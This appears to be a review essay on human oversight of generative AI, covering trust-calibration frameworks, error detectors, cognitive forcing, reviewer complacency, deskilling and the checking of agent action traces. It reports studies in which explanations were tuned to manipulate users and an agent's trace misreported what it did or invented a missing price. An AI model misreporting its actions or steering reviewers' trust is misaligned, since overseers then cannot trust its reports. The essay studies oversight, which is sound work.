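Asking for a trust rating requires much less monitoring, and in one test, people who gave ratings relied on the AI about as much as people who did not. But those participants had no reason to misreport, whereas doctors who learned that a rating of 9 triggers a ten-second pause might start answering 8 to avoid the pause.

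## A framework that combines error estimates, user models and explanations

*Calibrating Trust in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Tennakoon, Danso and Zhao, 2025) presents a framework that uses an error detector to estimate whether a draft is wrong and a profile of the doctor to help predict how they will react to it. The framework also has an engine that chooses an explanation and a feedback loop that learns from the reviewer's response.

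In the clinic, the detector might estimate an 80% chance that the ibuprofen draft is wrong. The engine would use that estimate, the doctor's expertise and the risk of the task to decide which explanation to show beside the draft. If the doctor then caught the mistake, the system would raise its estimates of her expertise and of how well that explanation works.

### The error detector

The detector is a fairly simple classifier trained on 1,000 expert-labelled outputs. It uses the generative model's confidence, the uncertainty in its choice of words, the length of the output, and agreement with any retrieved sources. For code, it also checks the syntax.

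The detector's AUC, a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, was 0.84. Given one wrong output and one correct output chosen at random, the detector would rate the wrong one as riskier 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Removing the confidence signal lowered the detector's AUC by 0.12, more than removing the source check (0.08) or the uncertainty measures (0.05). The detector therefore relies most on the signal that is least useful when a model is confidently wrong. The source check is more likely to catch the ibuprofen draft, provided that the retrieved material includes the patient's medication list.

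A detector with an AUC of 0.84 is useful but still makes many mistakes. If its scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, a threshold that flags 80% of wrong outputs also flags about 29% of correct ones. About 74% of flagged outputs are then wrong if half of all outputs are wrong, but only about 13% are if 5% of all outputs are wrong.

AUC also measures only the ranking, so a detector that halved every probability would have the same AUC. But the framework needs accurate probabilities because it compares them with the reviewer's trust.

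### Predicting trust

Tennakoon and colleagues predict how much a reviewer will trust an output after seeing a particular explanation:

*T* = *a*(1 − *p*) + *bE* + *cX*

Here *T* is predicted trust, *p* is the estimated probability of an error, *E* is the reviewer's expertise and *X* is the effectiveness of the explanation. All four run from 0 to 1. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1 and set how much each factor matters. *X* is meant to include strength of evidence, level of detail and relevance to the reviewer, among other things.

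The engine then looks for the explanation with the lowest expected loss:

loss = (*T* − *R*)² + time cost + effort cost

*R* is the output's estimated reliability, 1 − *p*. The squared term is large when trust is far above or far below reliability. The two penalty terms are larger for explanations that take long to read or are hard to follow, and a designer can change the weight of each term. The clinic might give reading time little weight for drug advice and more for appointment reminders.

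For example, let *a* = 0.6, *b* = *c* = 0.2 and *E* = 0.5, and ignore the costs. For an output with a reliability of 0.2, a weak explanation (*X* = 0.1) gives *T* = 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.24. The table compares the weak explanation with a strong one.

| Output | Weak explanation (*X* = 0.1) | Strong explanation (*X* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Probably wrong (*R* = 0.2) | *T* = 0.24, loss = 0.0016 | *T* = 0.40, loss = 0.0400 |
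| Probably right (*R* = 0.95) | *T* = 0.69, loss = 0.0676 | *T* = 0.85, loss = 0.0100 |

The engine would choose the weak explanation for the output that is probably wrong and the strong one for the output that is probably right. With these numbers, the choice switches at a reliability of 0.5.

This makes sense if explanations mainly persuade, but it is a strange way to treat evidence. A good explanation for the ibuprofen draft would be a link to the medication list with warfarin highlighted. This is strong, relevant evidence, so *X* would be high, and the formula would predict that the doctor trusts the draft more after seeing it, when she should trust it less. Because *X* can only add to trust, the formula cannot represent the effect of an explanation that exposes an error.

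The expertise term has the same problem. Raising *E* from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.1 to predicted trust, however bad the draft is. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment, trained tutors were more willing than non-tutors to reject the AI's advice.

The working system may avoid some of this because it predicts trust with a small neural network, which can learn that some explanations lower trust. Tennakoon and colleagues trained the network on pilot data. The linear formula may be mostly a way of presenting the idea.

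A better trust formula would still depend on the detector's error estimate. If the detector gave the ibuprofen draft only a 5% chance of being wrong, *R* would be 0.95 and the engine would choose the strong explanation. The doctor's predicted trust in a dangerous draft would then be 0.85 instead of 0.69.

### Matching trust or maximising it

Tennakoon and colleagues also give the engine a different goal, which is to choose the explanation that maximises *T* within limits on time and effort. In the example, the engine would then select the strong explanation for both outputs, raising trust in the output that is probably wrong from 0.24 to 0.40.

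The sentence may just be loosely worded, since the decision rule itself minimises the loss. But a developer who took it literally would build a tool for persuading reviewers. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin used a model of user behaviour to tune explanations. The tuned explanations made people's decisions more accurate or less fair, depending on the target, and people generally did not notice anything odd.

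Legitimate goals can conflict too. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used data from 142 people choosing exercise prescriptions to train policies that select among four kinds of AI support. In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, policies trained for accuracy led to more accurate decisions than the alternatives. A policy trained to help people learn the task worked less well, beating the accuracy policy on learning only in the smaller experiment and only among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. A clinic that wants correct replies now but also wants its doctors to become more skilled over time would have to decide how much weight to give each goal.

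### Choosing an explanation with a bandit algorithm

The engine chooses the type of explanation with a contextual bandit algorithm, which tries different types to learn which gives the lowest loss. The name comes from a gambler trying several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, to find out which pays best. "Contextual" means that the best choice may depend on the situation, here the reviewer's expertise, the error probability and the risk.

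Tennakoon and colleagues use a version called Thompson sampling. To simplify, let a success be a draft that the doctor judges correctly. With experienced doctors and risky drafts, the clinic's tool has had 8 successes in 10 tries with a link to the record, and 3 in 5 with a written rationale. For the next draft, it would:

1. draw a plausible success rate for each explanation at random, from a range that is wider for the explanation with fewer tries
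2. show the explanation with the higher draw
3. record whether the doctor judged the draft correctly, and adjust the range

If the tool started with no preference, it would now show the rationale about one time in five. That would test whether the rationale helps, while leaving it off most drafts.

The last step is difficult because it requires knowing whether the draft was right. In the experiment, experts had labelled every output in advance, but a clinic has no such labels. If the tool used its own error estimate instead, it would learn which explanations make doctors agree with that estimate.

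Henrique and Santos (2025) acknowledge in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* that their method also needs immediate and accurate feedback. Their bandit advises whether to trust the person's opinion, the AI's or both. They ran it on records from earlier experiments about speed dating, released defendants and colonoscopies. Its choices would have earned 10–38% more reward than people with AI did. No live users saw the advice, and a different algorithm did best on each dataset. On one set of 2,400 speed-dating predictions, the best algorithm got about 2,263 right and the worst got 960, compared with 1,537 for people with AI.

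A live test by Bhatt and colleagues suggests that adapting support to the individual is worthwhile when no single kind of support works throughout a task. They compared a bandit algorithm, which learned from scratch for each person, with fixed support and with a policy based on other people's results. On an image-labelling task with 30 people, one version of the bandit beat all the alternatives. The researchers had corrupted the images so that the AI was unreliable for some animals and a panel's labels were unreliable for others. On exam questions, with 50 people and an old OpenAI model, the bandit did no better than always showing the model's answer. Adapting could add little there because most people did better with the model's help.

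### Updating the reviewer's expertise

After each review, the framework updates the reviewer's profile:

new *E* = (1 − *r*) × old *E* + *r* × performance

This has the same form as Srinivasan and Thomason's running estimate of trust. With *r* = 0.1, a doctor at 0.50 who catches an error (performance = 1) rises to 0.55.

The expertise estimate depends heavily on how performance is defined, which Tennakoon and colleagues leave fairly open. If it is defined as making the right decision, the obvious choice, then a doctor who approves every draft unread performs well whenever the draft is correct. After 20 correct drafts in a row, her estimated expertise would rise from 0.50 to 0.94.

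Tennakoon and colleagues recommend brief cues for experts and more detailed explanations for novices, so the tool would now explain less to someone who isn't reading the drafts. A safer profile would score the user's judgments of right and wrong drafts separately.

### The experiment

The test used 2,000 texts, 1,500 pieces of code and 1,500 images, and half of these 5,000 outputs were wrong. One text contained the false claim that the 1918 influenza pandemic originated in New York City, and one AI-generated medical image had a caption describing a tumour that was not there. Two experts labelled each output and a third settled disagreements. In 300 cases the error was invalid code syntax, which ordinary programming software would catch without a reviewer.

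The 360 participants came from the crowdwork sites Prolific and MTurk, and 120 each described themselves as novice, intermediate or expert. Each person reviewed about 50 outputs with no explanation, a fixed explanation or an adaptive one.

| Outcome | Adaptive compared with none | Adaptive compared with fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection rate | 16.3 points higher (standard error 1.5) | 8.1 points higher (standard error 1.2) |
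| Mean squared calibration error | 0.053 lower | 0.027 lower |
| Time to decide | No significant difference (p = .14) | Shorter |
| Reported workload | Modestly lower | About 10% lower |

The differences in detection and calibration were statistically significant (p < .001). If these results are accurate, the gains are large. A reviewer who saw 25 wrong outputs would catch about four more with adaptive explanations than with none, in about the same time.

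### Which part produced the gain

The adaptive and fixed conditions differed in several ways at once.

| | Fixed explanations | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Error estimate | Not used | Helped determine what people saw |
| Reviewer's expertise | Not used | Helped determine what people saw |
| Content | Highlighted words, lines of code or image regions | Could include evidence, reasons and signs of uncertainty |
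| Time on screen | 15 seconds | Varied |

The difference in content between the two kinds of explanation could by itself explain much of the result. The fixed explanations marked the five words, the three to five lines of code or the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the model most. Highlighting "New York City" does not help anyone find out where the pandemic began, whereas a passage from a history of the pandemic might. Tennakoon and colleagues describe the two kinds of explanation as comparable in content and length, although highlights are meant to show what influenced the model and evidence helps people check its output.

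There was already reason to doubt that highlights of this kind were a strong baseline. An experiment in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found no sign that explanations of individual predictions improved accuracy or trust calibration. In the framework's test, fixed explanations did raise detection by about 8 points over no explanations. Still, a fixed display of evidence would have been a much stronger baseline, and it might have matched the adaptive system.

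The error estimate could also have produced much of the effect. *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate the effect of an error estimate from that of an explanation. Twelve people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents with the help of AI-written answers, some containing planted errors. GPT-5 marked suspect sentences, and three of the four displays presented the same marks in increasing detail.

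| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| One colour for contradicted sentences, another for unsupported ones | 87.5% |
| Two colours and a written explanation | 86.9% |

All three displays with highlights did significantly better than no highlights, and adding the explanation produced no further measurable gain (p = .84). People still tended to rank the displays with more information as more useful. They opened the source documents less often with the explanation (9.1 times per 20 tasks) than with two colours alone (12.3), though differences of this size between the displays could be due to chance (p = .06).

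The study had only 12 participants, so it may have missed a worthwhile benefit from explanations. Its detector, which flagged all 104 planted errors and only 19 of 501 sound sentences, was also far better than the framework's. In a later round, Kamei and colleagues deliberately reversed labels in some tasks. Accuracy was 78.6% on those tasks and 90.0% on the others, but the tasks themselves differed, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. Still, the study shows that a good error estimate can help people without any user model.

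Reviewers in the adaptive condition could have benefited from the estimate even if they never saw a number. If doubtful outputs tended to come with signs of uncertainty, those signs served as a warning. Someone who simply followed the detector, with a threshold that treats both kinds of mistake equally, would judge roughly 76% of outputs correctly. The experiment had no detector-alone condition, so it is unclear how much the reviewers added.

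No condition removed only the user model. Tennakoon and colleagues report gains for novices, intermediates and experts, but a system that ignored expertise could have helped all three groups too. Their advice to give novices more detail and experts less is also untested, because they did not randomly assign people at each level to different amounts of detail.

The 15-second viewing time may also have skewed the comparison of time and workload. It was the median time people spent with adaptive explanations in a pilot, so about half of those viewings were shorter. If people in the fixed condition had to wait the full 15 seconds every time, the wait could have made them slower and more tired, whatever the explanation contained.

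### Better judgement or more suspicion

The main outcomes do not include the false alarm rate, so reviewers could have caught more errors only because they became more suspicious. For example, if reviewers without explanations caught 60% of errors and rejected 20% of correct outputs, an adaptive system that made them more suspicious but no better at telling correct outputs from errors could raise those rates to 76% and about 35%. That gain in detection would match the one in the experiment.

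The improvement in calibration does not rule this out. Half of the outputs were wrong, so people whose average trust was 73% would be overtrusting by 23 points. Lowering every rating by 23 points, for right and wrong outputs alike, would reduce the mean squared error by 0.053, which equals the whole improvement over no explanation.

Tennakoon and colleagues write that novices' trust fell where accuracy was lower and rose where it was higher, which would be evidence against a uniform drop in trust. The false alarm rate would settle the question, and they could calculate it from their logs, which recorded whether each decision was correct.

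It is also unclear what the calibration error measures. The formulas define reliability as 1 − *p*, the detector's estimate, but the text also calls it "true reliability". If the researchers scored trust against the expert labels, a lower error means that people's trust better matched how reliable the outputs were. If they scored it against the detector's estimate, a lower error may only mean that the adaptive system got people to agree with that estimate.

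### The analysis with fewer errors

Tennakoon and colleagues recognise that few real systems are wrong half the time, and they report results for lower error rates.

| Share of outputs that were wrong | Gain in error detection over fixed explanations |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2 points |
| 10% | 6.1 points |
| 20% | 7.8 points |
| 50% (main experiment) | 8.1 points |

They made the smaller shares by replacing wrong outputs in the dataset with correct ones. They mention no new participants, so they probably reanalysed the same reviews. If so, half of the outputs everyone reviewed contained errors, and the analysis cannot show whether people would miss more errors when errors are rare, as the students looking for cancerous cells did.

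The pattern is also odd for a reanalysis because the detection rate counts only wrong outputs, so removing some of them at random should make the gain noisier but not steadily smaller. The original set had only 2,500 correct outputs, too few for a set of 5,000 with 5% errors. With 50 reviews from each of 120 people, a 5% error rate leaves about 300 reviews of wrong outputs per condition. At detection rates of 70% to 85%, the standard error of the difference would be roughly 3 points, which is hard to reconcile with the reported p-value of .012 for a gain of 4.2 points.

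There may be a good explanation for this, such as a second round of reviews that the paper leaves out. Without one, the analysis is poor evidence that the framework works at realistic error rates. Even if the gain of 4.2 points is real, it would be modest at an error rate of 5%. Among 1,000 drafts with 50 errors, reviewers would catch about two more errors, and if the false alarm rate rose by a single point, they would wrongly flag another nine or ten correct drafts.

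### Figures that do not match

The introduction mentions "over one hundred participants", while the methods and results report 360. The abstract lists GPT-4 and Stable Diffusion as the sources of the outputs, but the dataset description lists GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a system that retrieves documents.

The reported gains also vary. In one passage, novices' error detection rate is about 16 percentage points higher than with no explanation, and in another they gain "over 16%" compared with fixed explanations. The second figure could be a relative gain, since a rise from 50% to 58% would be a 16% increase, but the text doesn't specify this.

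One of the statistical tests also looks wrong. A difference of 16.3 points with a standard error of 1.5 should produce an overall chi-squared statistic of around 100 or more, but the reported value is 42.7. The test may cover only part of the data, or one of the numbers may be a mistake.

Together, these minor slips are a reason to check the raw data, which Tennakoon and colleagues offer on request, before relying on the exact size of the gains.

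### Comparisons that would isolate each part

A better test would use the same outputs in every condition, draw explanations from the same set, and add or change one part at a time.

| Condition | Compared with | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Output with a warning when the detector suspects an error | Output alone | The error estimate |
| Warning and a fixed display of evidence | Warning alone | The evidence |
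| Warning and an explanation chosen for the output, ignoring the reviewer | Warning and the fixed display | Adapting to the output |
| Full system with the reviewer's own profile | Full system with another reviewer's profile | The user model |
| Full system | Full system that never updates | The feedback loop |

The researchers should also score the detector alone on the same outputs, which requires no participants.

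Another reviewer's profile is a better control than no profile, because the display still varies as much and only the match to the person is missing. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) uses this control in a study of how to order the explanations for recommendations. Its 122 participants saw explanations ordered by their own profile, by somebody else's and by the whole group's. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) uses a simpler version, in which people in the role of managers at a bike-sharing company worked with a display that was either matched to their earlier ratings or picked at random.

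The table has seven conditions, so groups of 120 would require 840 people. If the reported standard error of 1.2 points is right, groups of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 3.4-point difference in the detection rate. The user model might well contribute less than that. With a realistic error rate, the test would have to be even larger.

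## Reviewers' effort, attention and skill over time

Participants in the framework's experiment reviewed about 50 outputs each, but the clinic's doctors would review thousands. A design that works in the first hour may fail once the doctors stop looking closely.

Suppose 2 drafts in 100 are wrong, a careful check takes two minutes, and a doctor catches half of the errors. For every error she catches, she spends 200 minutes checking. If she skips a check, the draft is fine 98 times in 100, and she may never hear about the other two. She has a 55% chance of seeing 30 correct drafts in a row, after which checking the next one can feel pointless. Psychologists call the resulting drop in watchfulness complacency.

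Her habit is reasonable enough, since most checks would find nothing. But the draft about ibuprofen looks like all the others, so she cannot save her effort for that one.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people decide when to follow an AI based on a general view of how good it is, and seldom weigh each recommendation and its explanation. If so, improving the explanations will do little for people who don't read them. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, also warn that clinicians' watchfulness is an unreliable safeguard, and suggest designs to help clinicians stay watchful.

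### Making people judge first

Buçinca and colleagues borrowed cognitive forcing, a remedy from medicine that interrupts a quick judgement as a person makes it, for instance with a checklist or by asking a doctor to rule out another diagnosis. With AI, it usually means making people judge for themselves before they see the AI's answer.

In one experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

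Some participants worked without AI, and some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, people answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
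| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity of the system (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers on questions the AI got wrong, though people still did much better on those questions with no AI. It did not raise overall accuracy, and the averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient less often with forcing (about 67% of the time) than without it (about 72%). If the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, forcing would lower their accuracy from about 69% to 65%. That might still be worthwhile where missed errors do serious harm.

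The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than a 30-second wait.

Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least. Average trust and liking were only slightly lower with forcing, and those differences could be due to chance. But participants used each design for just 13 questions, and a doctor who faces the same obstacle forty times a day may be less patient.

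The benefit also varied between people. On a stricter measure, which required the best replacement as well as the right ingredient, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly when the AI was wrong (from 2% to 11%). Everyone else went from 3% to 6%. Both groups got better at picking the ingredient.

### Physicians who judged first and then gave way

Judging first did not help in a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Final-year medical students, whom the paper counts as physicians, made up 37.5% of the group.

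The AI was a classifier that gave one of the same two labels. The researchers edited its labels to control how often it was wrong, and told participants that it had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. Its edited labels were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the sound and the on-screen picture also came from different recordings, as a further sign that something had broken.

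Half of the participants saw the AI's label before they listened. The other half listened, gave their own answer, then saw the label and could change their minds. Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the label first.

The groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks (p = .037), but the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance (roughly p = .09, calculated from the published averages). The study is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, and no evidence that judging first helps.

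The first answers of participants who judged before seeing the label suggest why. These answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so the participants could still do the task, but they then changed right answers to the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI, perhaps because of the advertised 96%. Only 12.5% of all participants mentioned the AI's declining reliability unprompted, and 37.5% did when asked whether the system had changed.

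Cognitive forcing has reviewers form their own opinion before seeing the AI's, but it can't make them keep it. It may still help some people, as in the alien-medicine puzzles, where the participants who relied most on AI did better when they had to answer first. The malfunction in the heart-sound study was also unusual, since few systems go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases.

Applying the result to generated text is an inference. A physician can commit to "normal" or "abnormal" in seconds, but responding to a patient's message before seeing the AI's draft would mean writing the whole reply. The clinic could instead ask the physician one narrow question before showing the draft, such as whether this patient can take ibuprofen. Unlike a label, a draft also comes with reasons, which could change how readily the physician defers to the AI.

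### Confidence displays, reflective questions and other prompts

Other designs show the AI's answer and add something to make people think about it. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six such additions, with 18 people for each. Each of the 108 participants made 20 choices between two photographed meals, looking for the one that would better control the blood sugar of someone with type 2 diabetes. For each choice, they answered first alone, then after seeing GPT-4o's pick, and a third time with one of the additions.

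| Addition | Reported effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI's confidence, with an estimate of the user's | Improved (p = .004) |
| A written explanation, or a picture with the foods labelled | One improved accuracy (p = .018) and the other did not (p = .673), but the paper contradicts itself on which |
| A bar chart of the AI's and the user's past results | No significant change (p = .092) |
| Three reflective questions about the meals | No significant change (p = .302) |
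| Users enter their own confidence and guess the AI's | No significant change (p = .674) |

Participants were poor at telling when to switch to the AI's pick. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 42% of the time (200 of 481 cases). When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong one 46% of the time (94 of 203).

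The confidence display has the clearest result. However, when GPT-4o estimated a user's confidence from their earlier choices, its prompt also included the right answer to the current question. A low estimate could therefore have hinted to the user that their usual kind of choice was wrong this time. A real product could not offer that hint, because it would not have the answer in advance.

The results for reflective questions are harder to interpret. According to the text, the questions significantly lowered trust, but a table gives the same figures for the bar chart. According to one passage, the questions improved the calibration of reliance, but a later passage describes calibration as reduced.

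Participants in all six groups had already answered twice before they saw their group's addition. One said, "I had already made my mind up by the third phase." The additions might have more effect if they appeared with the AI's first suggestion. The paper tests accuracy only within each group of 18, so its results cannot be used to rank the six designs.

### Three months of overseeing a learning assistant

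These experiments were all too short for reviewers to become bored. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw a chatbot that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Alongside their teaching, the tutors read anonymised conversations and wrote feedback on at least five a week, saying how the chatbot should have behaved.

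This was action research, in which researchers study a real workplace, change something and observe what happens. One researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings, and the team ran two workshops and four questionnaires.

The workload was tolerable, and the tutors had enough freedom in how they did the work. They complained mainly that it was repetitive and its purpose doubtful. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because the job was meant to help students and reading chat logs didn't feel like helping anyone. The tutors did not know whether their feedback changed the assistant, and they were unsure what the assistant was supposed to do. One noticed that they had treated something as a fault in one chat and taken the opposite view in another.

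In week 9 the researchers introduced six changes, which the tutors used for about three weeks.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | Among the most valued; it made the work less monotonous, though still repetitive |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Also among the most valued; it created "a sense of community" |
| An inbox with comments on the tutors' feedback | Welcome, but tutors wanted comments more often |
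| New instructions for the assistant, based on the tutors' feedback | Gave the work more purpose, but happened only once |
| A button to save a conversation for later | Little needed, though one tutor used it to collect cases to discuss |
| One-way messages to students | Some tutors used them for more direct corrections, but they did little to connect tutors with students |

The tutors were right to doubt their influence. Their feedback changed the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for a missing link between what overseers report and what the system does. Someone in charge of the course also has to decide what counts as a good answer, because an interface can't.

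This is useful evidence about why people lose interest in oversight, but it does not show that the changes improved oversight. The researchers did not measure how many bad answers the tutors caught. They also introduced all six changes at once and had no comparison group. In the questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported feeling more competent after the changes, but seven rated the task as no more sociable than before, or less so, despite praising the sharing page.

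The filter could even weaken oversight if tutors use it to avoid dull conversations, since these can contain serious mistakes. A sensible compromise would be to let reviewers choose some of their cases and assign the rest at random.

Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, which made the job more rewarding. But Faas and colleagues see a risk in this, because a reviewer who learns from the assistant how to judge answers is less able to judge the assistant's answers independently.

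### Whether using AI erodes the skills of oversight

A bored reviewer can start paying attention again, but attention won't help a reviewer who can no longer recognise an error. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI causes this loss of skill. The longest-running evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to search the bowel for growths that could become cancer, and AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. Researchers can test for lost skill by counting the growths doctors find when the AI is off.

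*Augmentation or erosion?* details a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in Norway.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Examinations without AI | 795 before its introduction, 648 after | 1,753 before its use, 1,521 after its removal |
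| Growths counted | Adenomas, a type that can become cancer | Polyps of at least 5 mm |
| Examinations that found one | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |
| Odds of finding one, after compared with before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76–1.12); less experienced: 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The Polish result is alarming if AI caused it, but the study compared two three-month periods without a control group. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds. The study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths. Other measures, such as the number of adenomas per examination, did not fall significantly.

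The Norwegian trial is the strongest evidence against a general loss of skill. It followed the same doctors before, during and after their use of AI. But it had no control group either, and its experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The uncertainty range for these doctors also includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study, so the two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest.

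AI might even help beginners learn. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards, but the last figure was no real improvement on the first after adjusting for differences between patients. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but the study covered only six doctors.

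Randomised experiments give better evidence of cause, though they cover minutes instead of months. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants GPT-5 for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying from the AI.

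The second experiment fixed this by testing people before the AI appeared. The gap shrank among its 585 participants, with those given the AI solving 71% of the final problems and those without it solving 77% (p = .019). How people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain this difference in scores.

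Fifteen minutes is too short for participants to have forgotten fractions. Those with AI had probably practised less, and some may have stopped trying because their pay did not depend on correct answers. This still matters for oversight, because a reviewer used to immediate answers may give up on a difficult check. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people who asked a simulated AI for help did worse once it was gone, though this may be because weaker solvers asked more often.

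*Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin that is closer to reviewing generated output. Among 52 programmers, those with AI access were worse at reading and debugging code, the skills they would need to check what an AI writes. The programmers were learning something new, so the result is about failing to gain skills rather than losing existing ones.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises the other study, which tested people's ability to verify claims over several weeks. AI helped while it was available, but people's accuracy on new items immediately after using it declined from week to week. Their accuracy before each session's assistance did not detectably improve. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues that found neither a loss of skill nor lasting learning once the AI was gone.

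The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Mitchell and colleagues make. People who let AI do a task get less practice and can do worse without it soon afterwards. None of these studies tested whether months of reviewing AI-written drafts make an experienced doctor worse at spotting errors, so that is still unknown.

The clinic could find out by giving the tool to a random half of its doctors first. Every few months, both groups would review the same set of drafts with planted errors and write a few replies unaided. If the doctors with the tool fell behind, the clinic could set aside some messages each week for them to answer without a draft and see whether the gap closed.

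## Overseeing agents that act in many steps

Suppose the clinic replaces its drafting tool with an agent, which can act as well as write. When the patient on warfarin asks for more tablets, the agent reads her record, renews the prescription, sends it to a pharmacy, books a blood test and messages her about what it has done. A doctor who reads only the message may find nothing wrong, even if the agent chose a pharmacy near an address she left two years ago.

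The doctor therefore has to check the process as well as the result, including choices that nobody specified. Timing also matters more than with a draft, because some actions, such as sending a message or deleting a file, cannot be undone.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, points out that what people see depends on when they step in. A doctor who approves the plan "send the prescription to her pharmacy" can't tell which pharmacy the agent will use. The survey describes asking only after an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

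### Reading the record of a run

Most agents produce an action trace, a record of their plans, actions and stated reasons, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using these traces. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

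In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked.

| Task | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the basket held two |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually failed to scroll down to the relevant recipes |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent estimated a child's price that it could not find |

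The agent estimated the child's price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. In the pizza task it was also wrong, and the participant read it and believed it. Reading the trace more carefully would not have helped, but checking the basket would have.

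For the second study, the researchers wrote shorter summaries by hand in three designs. Participants judged whether an agent's finished answer was correct. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study.

| Design | What it shows | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The steps in order | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
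| Citation | A short text with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each design had its own three tasks, so the differences may be due to the tasks. But participants' written responses suggest a weakness of the flowchart. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can make mistakes while carrying out a sensible series of steps, and a summary of the steps hides those mistakes.

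### Stating requirements and assumptions

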